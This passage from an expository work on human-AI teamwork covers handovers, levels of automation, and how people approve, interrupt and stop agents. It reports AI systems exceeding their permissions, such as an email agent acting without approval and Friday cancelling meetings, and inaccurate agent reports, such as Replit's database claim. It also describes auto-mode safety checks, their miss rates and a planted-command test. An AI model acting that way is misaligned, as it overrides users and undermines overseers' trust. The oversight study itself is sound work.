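| Pilot | Team score | Efficiency at targets | Status updates | Repeated requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenter | 398 | 939 | 25.5 | 0.41 |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | 866 | 19.3 | 0.47 |
| Software | 293 | 820 | 14.9 | 0.71 |

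Crews with the software pilot scored about as well as crews with an inexperienced person (293 versus 249, a difference that was not statistically significant). But the software pilot's crews were less efficient at the targets, where the crew had to exchange the right information in time. Their score of 293 is also somewhat too high, because the software pilot stopped interacting with its crew in four missions and the researchers replaced the scores from those missions with statistical estimates.

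Cooke and colleagues found that crews with a software pilot gave the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. They conclude that these crews asked for information more than they offered it, but their counts don't fully support this, because the crews made only about five or six inquiries about each other's status per mission. That number hardly changed across missions, whereas crews with an inexperienced human pilot went from 14 inquiries to 7 by the last mission, as one would expect if people were learning what their teammates needed.

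The experimenter's crews did best on almost everything, and their scores improved with practice even though the other two members were beginners. Timely information probably helped, but the experimenter was also the best pilot, scoring 854 individually against 765 for the inexperienced people and 608 for the software. The experiment can't separate the effect of communication from that of piloting skill.

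*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment with the same kind of crew, in which a person pretended to be an AI pilot that never offered anything unasked. Thirty crews flew one normal mission and then four with failures, such as missing flight data or a broken chat link. During the failures, the navigator and photographer volunteered more information to each other, and came to trust each other more and the pilot less.

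The pilot's silence may not have been the reason, because the pilot also malfunctioned and, in one of the failures, gave deceptive answers. It is also unclear whether people volunteered less information to it. Bhatti and colleagues write in their abstract that people did, but the detailed results show that the navigator volunteered more.

### A kitchen where messages didn't help

The most direct challenge to two-way communication comes from a study that used a cooking game, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). People made burgers with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each partner moved a chef around a narrow ring-shaped kitchen and tried to fill orders before they expired. Each could see everything the other did or carried, but a chef holding lettuce could be making either of two burgers. People moved their chef with the keyboard but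 had to use the mouse to send one of 11 ready-made messages, such as a request for bread. The agent wrote its own messages of up to about ten words.

The researchers divided the players into four groups according to who could send messages. Everyone played three games with each of two versions of the agent. One version had an extra module for "theory of mind", which means working out what somebody else believes and intends. At regular intervals, the module described the person's habits, such as taking the most urgent order first, and suggested how the agent should adapt. The 68 people whose data the researchers kept had these average best scores:

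| Who could send messages | People | Agent without module | Agent with module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The group that could not exchange messages did best, and the group with two-way messaging did worst. The effect of communication was statistically significant, but the gap was only about 15 points, which is what a team earned for its simplest burger.

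People in this study felt slightly better understood by the agent with the module, whichever group they were in. Two-way messages did not cause this effect. People mostly said they felt understood because the agent's actions fitted theirs, for example because it didn't repeat work they were already doing. The module made no significant difference to the scores, although it had raised the average from 115.5 to 136 in an earlier test with a fixed computer program as the partner.

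The link between messages and lower scores is harder to explain. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one a game, so they can't have lost much time clicking. Reading may have taken more time. Most people who received the agent's messages said they found them hard to follow during play and watched its chef instead. Some also noticed that the agent's words didn't match its actions. Others found the messages useful because they could leave a job to the agent once it said it was doing it.

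Neither explanation accounts for the results of the group in which only people could send messages. Its members received no messages from the agent and sent hardly any, yet with the module they scored 12 points lower than the group without messages. Differences in skill between groups of 16 to 18 people may explain part of the pattern.

### When a message is worth its cost

Zhang and colleagues suggest that messages overburden people in a fast game, and cite an earlier experiment in which a communication style that included feedback increased people's workload. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the block collectors were racing for a cash prize and the drone crews had to exchange information before they reached each target. Messages were essential in both tasks because each person had information the others couldn't see.

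In the kitchen, a player could get most of that information by looking at the screen, so a message could add little, as Tambe's rule shows. A missed order lost 10 points. If there was a 20% chance that the partner hadn't noticed an order that was about to expire, a reminder was worth at most 2 points, and less if the partner was likely to miss the reminder too. Looking away from the stove could easily lose that many points. The researchers didn't vary the speed of the game or how much the players could see, so nobody can yet say which mattered more. Hiding half of the kitchen from each player would be a good test.

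The result is a reason for a robot in a real kitchen to rely on clear movements and say little, but only a weak reason for an agent that works out of sight to stay silent. Matt Robb, for example, had no way of knowing that Muse had accepted an offer for his keyboard unless Muse told him. But being told each time Muse confirmed to someone that the keyboard was still for sale would rarely have changed what he did.

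The cost of a message also depends on how many others the person has just received. Tambe's formula ignores this because it treats each message separately, as did the rule that made Gumbo suggest too much. A designer who uses the formula for people should therefore raise C_c for each message the person has recently received, or combine the less urgent messages into a single report.

A person can also learn something from an agent's silence if she knows what it would have reported. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something goes wrong in the next hour. If the agent reports 95% of problems, an hour without a message lowers the chance that something has gone wrong to about 0.6%. If it reports only half of them, the chance is still about 5%, and she has to check for herself. An agent that decides case by case whether to report, based on its estimate of what she already knows, sends fewer messages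 but makes its silence harder to interpret. For the few events that matter most, such as a deletion, a payment or a lost instruction, it is safer to agree in advance that the agent will always report them, even when it thinks she already knows.

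## How work is divided and control is handed over

In Tambe's exercises, the company knew before take-off which helicopter would scout and which would attack. A person and an agent, by contrast, often have to divide the work as they go, because neither knows at the start which steps the agent will be able to do. They also need a way to hand over the work when the agent gets stuck, without losing track of it.

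### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two MIT engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Later researchers usually quote the list in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
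| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto it, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

On this scale, Summer Yue asked her email agent for level 5 and got level 7. Numbered levels make such a gap easy to describe, and they are easy to write into rules. The engineering association SAE International publishes a separate scale for the car industry. At SAE level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car asks her to take over.

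Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that almost every approach to teamwork between people and machines relies on levels of this kind, both to judge the machine and to divide the work. They argue that a level specifies who acts but not how the two parties depend on each other while they work. Two of them, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, had helped write the 2004 account of joint activity.

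Their alternative is a table called an interdependence analysis. The designer splits a task into steps and rates whether each party can do each step alone, can do it but unreliably, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it at all. The designer then considers what help the other party could give, which may be essential or may just make the step more reliable or quicker. Wherever help is needed or useful, the designer writes down what each party must be able to see, foresee or change in the other's work. These are the step's requirements for observability, predictability and directability.

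In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had people pack a gift box with a wheeled robot that had an arm. The table uses this task as an example and takes the robot's abilities from the study. The last column applies the method of Johnson and colleagues to four of the eight steps.

| Step | Robot | Person | What they need from each other |
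| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay tissue paper in the box | Can do it, but unreliably | Can do it, or flatten the paper afterwards | She must see how the paper lies before the toy car covers it |
| Put a toy car on top | Can do it | Can do it | She must know that the car comes next, and be able to hold it back |
| Put on the lid | Cannot do it | Has to do it | She must know that the robot is leaving this to her, and the robot must see when the lid is on |
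| Fetch the ribbons | Can do it, but unreliably | Can do it | The robot must report a failure so that she can fetch them |

If the robot lays the paper, fetches the ribbons and reports each step afterwards, both steps are at level 7. But the person can fetch missing ribbons at any time before the wrapping starts, while she can easily flatten the paper only before the car is on it. A designer who knows only the level therefore has no reason to make the robot pause after laying the paper.

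One participant ran into this problem after the paper ended up squashed under the car. The participant offered to straighten the paper if the robot would hold the car. The robot could pick up objects, but its software was built on the assumption that only one party works on a step at a time, and it had already moved on. The robot replied that it couldn't put on the lid and asked for help with that. When the participant asked again, it said that it couldn't wrap the ribbons. The participant stopped asking and put the lid on.

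### Negotiating each step

The software, called MICoBot, was built to let the robot and the person settle in conversation who does what. Either can propose, accept or refuse. Before each step, the software compares the cost of the two choices:

cost if the robot does it = T_R

cost if the person does it = α × T_H / p

T_R is the robot's expected time, counting a failed attempt as the full time limit. T_H is the time the person would need, α is how much more her time is worth than the robot's, and p is the probability that she will agree to help. The researchers measured the robot's times in a simulator. A language model estimated how long each step would take a person and inferred p from the tone of the conversation so far. The software then looks for the division of all the remaining steps that takes the least time, after accounting for α and p, while respecting what the person has asked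 for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot needs one minute to fetch the ribbons but succeeds only half the time, and the limit is five minutes. Its expected time is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, or 3 minutes. The person would need half a minute, and α is 4, so her weighted time is 4 × 0.5 / p, or 2/p. If she is 80% likely to agree (p = 0.8), this is 2.5, and the robot asks her. If her refusals have lowered p to 50%, it is 4, and the robot tries by itself. Under this formula, people who rarely refuse therefore get more work. This is efficient, but a household might find it unfair if one member agrees more often than the others.

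If the person tells the robot to do something it can't, the software sets that request aside and the robot explains why it can't. In one trial, the robot asked a participant to open a package with scissors, and the participant told it to fetch the scissors and do the cutting itself. The robot offered to fetch them but said it couldn't open the package. The participant agreed, and they divided the task that way.

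Eighteen people each did one of three household tasks twice, once with MICoBot and once with a plain language model controlling the same robot. The teams using MICoBot finished the task in 14 of the 18 trials, compared with 5 for the plain model. All five came from the easiest task, opening a package and pouring its contents into a bowl, in which the robot needed help with only one step. Nobody using the plain model finished the other two tasks, packing a box and assembling a toy car. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the plain model, and 14 of the 18 preferred MICoBot.

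Negotiation can't explain all of the difference, because MICoBot had also learned from simulation which steps the robot was likely to fail at. The plain model had only a list of the robot's skills, so it often committed the robot to steps it couldn't do. A test with simulated people better isolates the effect of conversation. Compared with when both could start a conversation, the team did much worse when only the person could, because the robot had no way to ask for help, and slightly worse when only the robot could. This suggests that when a robot has limited abilities, most of the benefit of conversation comes from letting it say what it can't do.

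In the trials with real people, discussion raised the acceptance rate for MICoBot's requests from 55% to 86%. Yu and colleagues count this as a success because the robot could not finish without help. The higher rate could also mean that people got tired of refusing.

### Handing over a decision and waiting

A robot that asks for help with a gift box can wait for an answer. In 2000, the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California showed what happens when other people are waiting for the answer too. Each member of the research group had a software assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The Fridays rescheduled meetings, found speakers for the group's research talks and ordered lunch. They coordinated with each other using STEAM, the rules that Tambe had written for helicopters.

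*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a software assistant called Friday. Its hardest task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but she might not be at her desk to answer. The first version learned from her past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Meanwhile, the other attendees waited in the meeting room because their own assistants had received no message.

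The researchers then gave the user five minutes to answer, after which Friday decided by itself. This reduced the waiting but caused new problems. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't answer in time. After another time-out, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It had also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

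Both versions treated the handover as a single event. The user held the decision either for good or until a fixed deadline, however harmful a mistake would be. Scerri and colleagues replaced this with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. In their notation, H means the human has the decision and A means the agent has it. H(5)A means the human gets five minutes and then the agent decides. D stands for a change to the arrangements that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting.

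### Calculating the best sequence

The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to answer at each moment, and how much the delay costs everyone else. For as long as one party holds the decision,

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made then, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. The value of a longer strategy is a sum of such terms, one for each party's turn.

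This example uses invented numbers. The meeting is due to start now. The user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4. While the user holds the decision, there is a 50% chance that she answers at the end of each five-minute interval. Keeping the others waiting reduces the value by a total of 1 after five minutes, 4 after ten, 12 after fifteen and 30 from then on. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes reduces it by 2.

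| Strategy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| A: Friday decides at once | 4 |
| H: the user decides, however long she takes | 3.25 |
| H(5)A: five minutes for the user, then Friday | 6 |
| H(5)DH(10)A: five minutes for the user, then a postponement, ten more minutes for her, then Friday | 7.25 |

Waiting until the user answers is the worst choice, even though she is the best decision-maker and always answers eventually. With H(5)A, she answers in time in half the cases, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9. In the other half, Friday decides, for a value of 4 − 1 = 3, so the average is 6.

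The last strategy also starts with a 50% chance of 9. If she hasn't answered, Friday postpones the meeting. The first wait subtracts 1 and the postponement subtracts 2, but the next ten minutes subtract nothing because nobody expects the meeting to have started. There is a 75% chance that she answers in that time, which yields 10 − 3 = 7. Otherwise Friday decides, which yields 4 − 3 = 1. The average after postponing is 5.5, so the whole strategy averages half of 9 plus half of 5.5, or 7.25. Postponing is worthwhile here as long as it subtracts less than 4.5.

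A delay is most useful when the user is moderately likely to answer, since someone who answers quickly hardly needs the extra time and someone who never answers won't use it. Scerri and colleagues estimated the values for their own office. For a small meeting with the user at her desk, the value was 14.8 if Friday decided alone and −277 if it waited indefinitely. Asking and then deciding had a value of 41.9, and adding a delay raised this only to 42.05. When the user was away from the department, the delay lowered the value from 31.4 to 28.0.

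The version of Friday that people used day to day worked out the best next action in each of 2,800 possible situations for a meeting, rather than following a fixed sequence. Its choice depended on factors such as where the user was and how often the meeting had already been moved. Users answered in five minutes on average when at their computers, but took an hour when using a handheld device. The software penalized each further postponement more than the last and ruled out a fourth. Users could add their own rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

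Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled, and Friday made at least half of those changes without the user. None of the four early failures happened again. The evidence comes from the laboratory that built the system and has no comparison group, so it shows that the method can work in an office but not how much better it is than a simpler rule. For choosing speakers, the researchers found that a simpler rule would have been enough. Three lines of code, which asked the group's leader and then made the decision, closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full calculation.

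The users adapted too, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. They also felt they had less privacy, since Friday posted their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later listed privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons.

Friday's calculation assumes that any answer the user gives is correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether she will make a meeting, because she already knows where she is. It is much less reasonable when someone has to take over work they haven't been following.

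### Taking over a car

A driver whose car has been driving itself has to notice the request to take over, look at the road, understand what is happening, choose what to do, and get her hands and feet into position before she can steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how long this takes, with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators.

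The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within experiments show what made the difference:

| Change | Effect on the average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Having had one's eyes closed* | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
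| Other traffic around* | +0.49 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

The rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer experiments. The effect of traffic is especially uncertain because *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter take-over times in heavier traffic.

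Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a poor one. In the experiment with the longest average takeover time, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues describe an earlier review which found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds is adequate.

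A driver can also take control before she understands the traffic around her. The analysis counts a takeover as complete when the driver steers, brakes or presses a button, so a driver who brakes hard within a second gets an excellent score even if she hasn't noticed the lorry close behind her. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. They add that the figures are group averages, so some individuals will have taken much longer, and these are the people who crash.

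This explains why late handovers fail. A car that signals the driver to take over only when it has reached its limit leaves her a few seconds to do everything on the list. She can shorten some steps, but the easiest to skip is working out what is going on, because she is physically able to act without it.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. At 2:10:05 its autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot who was flying took over almost instantly, saying "I have the controls" and taking hold of the sidestick. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the sea, and all 228 people on board died.

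According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the two co-pilots noticed that the autopilot had disconnected but didn't know why, and they got no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The reading on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The screen that lists failures showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that they were flying too fast. The pilot raised the nose sharply, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

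The aircraft's signals then made the situation harder to understand. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but the system switched it off when the measured speed became too low to be valid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. Guidance bars on his main display also disappeared and reappeared in a different mode, which neither pilot mentioned. The BEA thinks he may have followed them, which would be a case of mode confusion.

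The co-pilots didn't share an understanding of the situation with each other either. The one flying never said what he was trying to do. On this aircraft, neither pilot can easily see how the other is moving his sidestick, so the second pilot noticed the climb only from the instruments. He told the first to go down, but didn't name an altitude or an angle to aim for. Later the second pilot took control without announcing it, and the first took it back almost at once, also without saying so. The BEA concluded that their failure to state and share their intentions made the problem harder to identify and solve.

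A calmer handover had taken place eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, when the captain went to rest. He left the co-pilot who was flying to brief the incoming co-pilot on the weather, the cloud and the radio. The BEA found that the briefing covered the necessary facts. But the captain didn't say in front of both co-pilots which of them was in charge, and he left no instructions for crossing the stormy zone ahead. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced of the two. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced co-pilot began to lead, though neither of them said so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and the stall warning stopped within seconds, by which time it was probably too late to recover.

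The crew's training contributed too. They had never practised manual flying at high altitude in these conditions, and the BEA found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings had also failed to use the emergency procedure. The autopilot could hardly have continued without reliable airspeed readings, so a sudden handover may have been unavoidable. Even so, the system could have displayed the reason for disconnecting. A message such as "airspeed unreliable, last steady flight at 2.5 degrees nose up" might have given the pilots a known pitch to work from while they worked out the rest.

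### What a handover should contain

Hospital staff hand over patients at every change of shift. They have more time for it than a pilot does, and they do it far more often. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a standard handover method, called I-PASS, among trainee doctors in nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*). The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver (MDedge, *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*).

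The order suits a busy receiver, who first learns how worried to be, then what has happened, what there is to do, and what to do if things go wrong. In the last step, the receiver repeats the main points in their own words, which shows the sender what the receiver has understood. On flight 447, the incoming co-pilot got a good summary from his colleague, but the captain left neither of them a contingency plan for the storms.

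After the hospitals introduced the programme, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. The spoken handovers were fuller but still took about two and a half minutes per patient, and doctors spent no less time with patients and their families.

AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, goes a little beyond the evidence when it calls I-PASS "the gold standard". The study compared each hospital before and after the change, without a control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Besides the list of five headings, the programme included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep it going. The share of trainees who said they had received handoff training rose from 60% to 99%, according to *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient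 handoffs*. A hospital that only printed the headings on a card might see a much smaller effect.

### When an agent returns a half-finished task

An agent that gets stuck has the same information to pass on as a doctor going off shift. Suppose a charity's manager asks an agent to move 4,000 addresses to a new mailing service before the next newsletter. It moves 3,100 of them, then stops because the other 900 have no record that the person agreed to receive mail. "I've finished most of it but need your input" would be true and nearly useless. Under the I-PASS headings, the agent could write something like this:

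| Part | What the agent could tell the manager |
| --- | --- |
| Severity | The newsletter goes out at 9 tomorrow. Unless you decide before then, 900 people won't get it. |
| Summary | I have moved 3,100 of 4,000 addresses, and the new service's own count agrees. The rest have no record of consent. |
| Actions | You need to decide what to do about the 900. I can do the rest in ten minutes. |
| Contingencies | Don't run the import again, because it would create duplicates. If I haven't heard from you by 8, I'll postpone the newsletter to noon, as you've allowed. |
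| Synthesis | Please tell me what you would like to happen at 9. |

The postponement is what Scerri and colleagues call a D. Without it, the agent would have to either wait while the deadline passed or decide about consent by itself, the two mistakes Friday made. In the last line, the agent asks for a plan because a reply of "OK" wouldn't show what the manager had understood. If she answers that everybody will get the newsletter at 9, the agent knows she has missed the point about the 900.

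Hospital handovers are between two doctors who share a vocabulary and have both seen many patients, but the manager may never have used the new mailing service. The evidence from I-PASS therefore supports the headings better than it supports any particular level of detail. The agent's summary can also be wrong in ways that a colleague's rarely is, as when Replit's agent said that a database could not be restored. For that reason the second row cites the mailing service's own count, though a link to the list of 900 addresses would be better.

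The agent should also say what it has left running. If it stops work but leaves an import scheduled for midnight, the manager may find the mailing list changing while she edits it, just as the two pilots took control from each other without saying so. One more line would prevent this: "I have stopped, nothing is scheduled except the newsletter, and I won't change the list until you reply."

The agent can often hand back only part of a task. MICoBot's robot asked people to drill the wheels onto the toy car but still fetched the parts, and four of the six teams finished. None finished when the plain model tried to leave almost everything to the robot. The charity's agent could likewise ask the manager for one decision and keep the rest of the job. She would then have less to take in, but she would learn less about how the mailing list works, which she will need to know if the agent fails completely.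 Practice can help people take over. Drivers took control a second faster on their second attempt, and the pilots of flight 447 had to fly by hand in conditions they had never practised.

The agent could also have raised the problem sooner. The missing records were in the file before the agent moved any addresses, so a check at the start would have found them while the manager was still at her desk and had the whole afternoon to decide.

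## How people approve, interrupt and stop an agent

The charity's manager let the agent work with her mailing list on its own, and it contacted her only when it got stuck. She could have supervised it more closely in four ways, each requiring her to understand something different when she made her decision.

| Way of supervising | What she does | What she has to understand at that moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
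| Action approval | Says yes or no to each command, such as "import batch 7" | What this command will do, and whether anything in the batch is wrong |
| Plan approval | Agrees to the steps before the agent starts | Whether the steps will achieve what she wants, and whether one is missing |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work and steps in | What the agent is doing now, and what a stop would leave half done |
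| Setting limits in advance | Forbids certain actions | Which actions could do serious harm, before she knows what will come up |

Action approval would have given her the most chances to say no, but the command for each batch looks the same whether or not the people in it agreed to receive mail. With plan approval, she would have had to notice that no step checked for consent. If she had watched the agent work, she would have had to be reading at the right moment. A limit such as "never import an address without a record of consent" would have worked while she was asleep, but only if she had thought of it beforehand and software had enforced it.

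People combine these methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set up controls before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results afterwards. They cared more about making supervision efficient than making it perfect, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

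*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies in a study of 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did less to help people correct such an action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

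### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

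More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn in this study lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every command can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. But Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings lead new users to approve each action.

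The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. And an interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted the right turns, or how many mistakes they let through.

The agent limited itself too. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were the commonest reasons for stopping on each side:

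| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
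| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

About one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for approval. Most of the others were about information or choices, so an agent that never needed permission would still have many reasons to stop. At least 14% of interruptions came from people who were ready to carry on without the agent, and these are weak evidence of how closely anyone was checking for errors. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions. Judging that would require the probabilities and consequences that determine when an agent should ask, which usage logs don't contain.

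The study is also limited to one company's models, and its findings about experience come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for software, which is unusually easy to test and review. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise individual actions least in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

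### The planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate automated check examines each action before the agent takes it. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and to allow the rest. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

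Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for an action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The high approval rate for actions suggested that many users were clicking without reading.

A high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The software recorded the tester's answer, but approving the command had no other effect.

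The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused, so using both would have stopped 943.

People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they may account for some of the difference. But fatigue is a very natural explanation, and the check's results did not change with session length.

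Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. Customers may well read commands more carefully when their own files are at risk. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how often this check blocked safe commands.

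The company's evidence from real projects is consistent with this but less controlled. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. People had also chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

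Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

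Even so, the change probably helped many users. They had already stopped approving actions one by one, so the automated check replaced very little human review. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking too often can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a reviewer who is asked about every command catches 5% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a filter sends her only a few commands and misses half of the dangerous ones. If she stays as alert as the testers were early on, she catches 17% of the other half, or 8.5% of the total, which is still very low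 but better than 5%.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

The gap between 39% and 3% makes plan approval look like the better safeguard. People might read plans more carefully for several reasons. A programmer may see a few plans in a day and hundreds of commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and in terms of what she wants, while a command may be a line of code whose effects she would have to look up. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't started, whereas rejecting a command holds up a job already under way. She may also lose an hour if she approves a bad plan.

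But people might reject plans more often than commands without paying them any more attention, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose people object to each step 3% of the time, the same rate at which they reject commands, and reject the whole plan if they object to any step. They would then reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

Someone who rejects a plan may like most of it and want one step changed, while someone who rejects a command usually doesn't want it to run. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to read one, often because the task is difficult.

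Anthropic's figures don't show which of these explanations is right. Its experiment planted dangerous commands but no bad plans, and people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study too easily trusted plans that looked plausible. A fair comparison would hide the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a command for others, then count how many noticed it. Without that test, the 39% shows that people are willing to send plans back, which helps make sure the agent does what they want, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

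### Checking that finds nothing

People can miss a mistake even when they are trying to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The colleagues included Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debates. The agent's code was correct in one condition and had a defect that made the checks fail in another. In a third, the defect was silent, so the code passed the checks and looked finished.

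Participants readily recognised that the code was faulty when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Asking them whether they were paying attention would therefore have been a poor test of their supervision.

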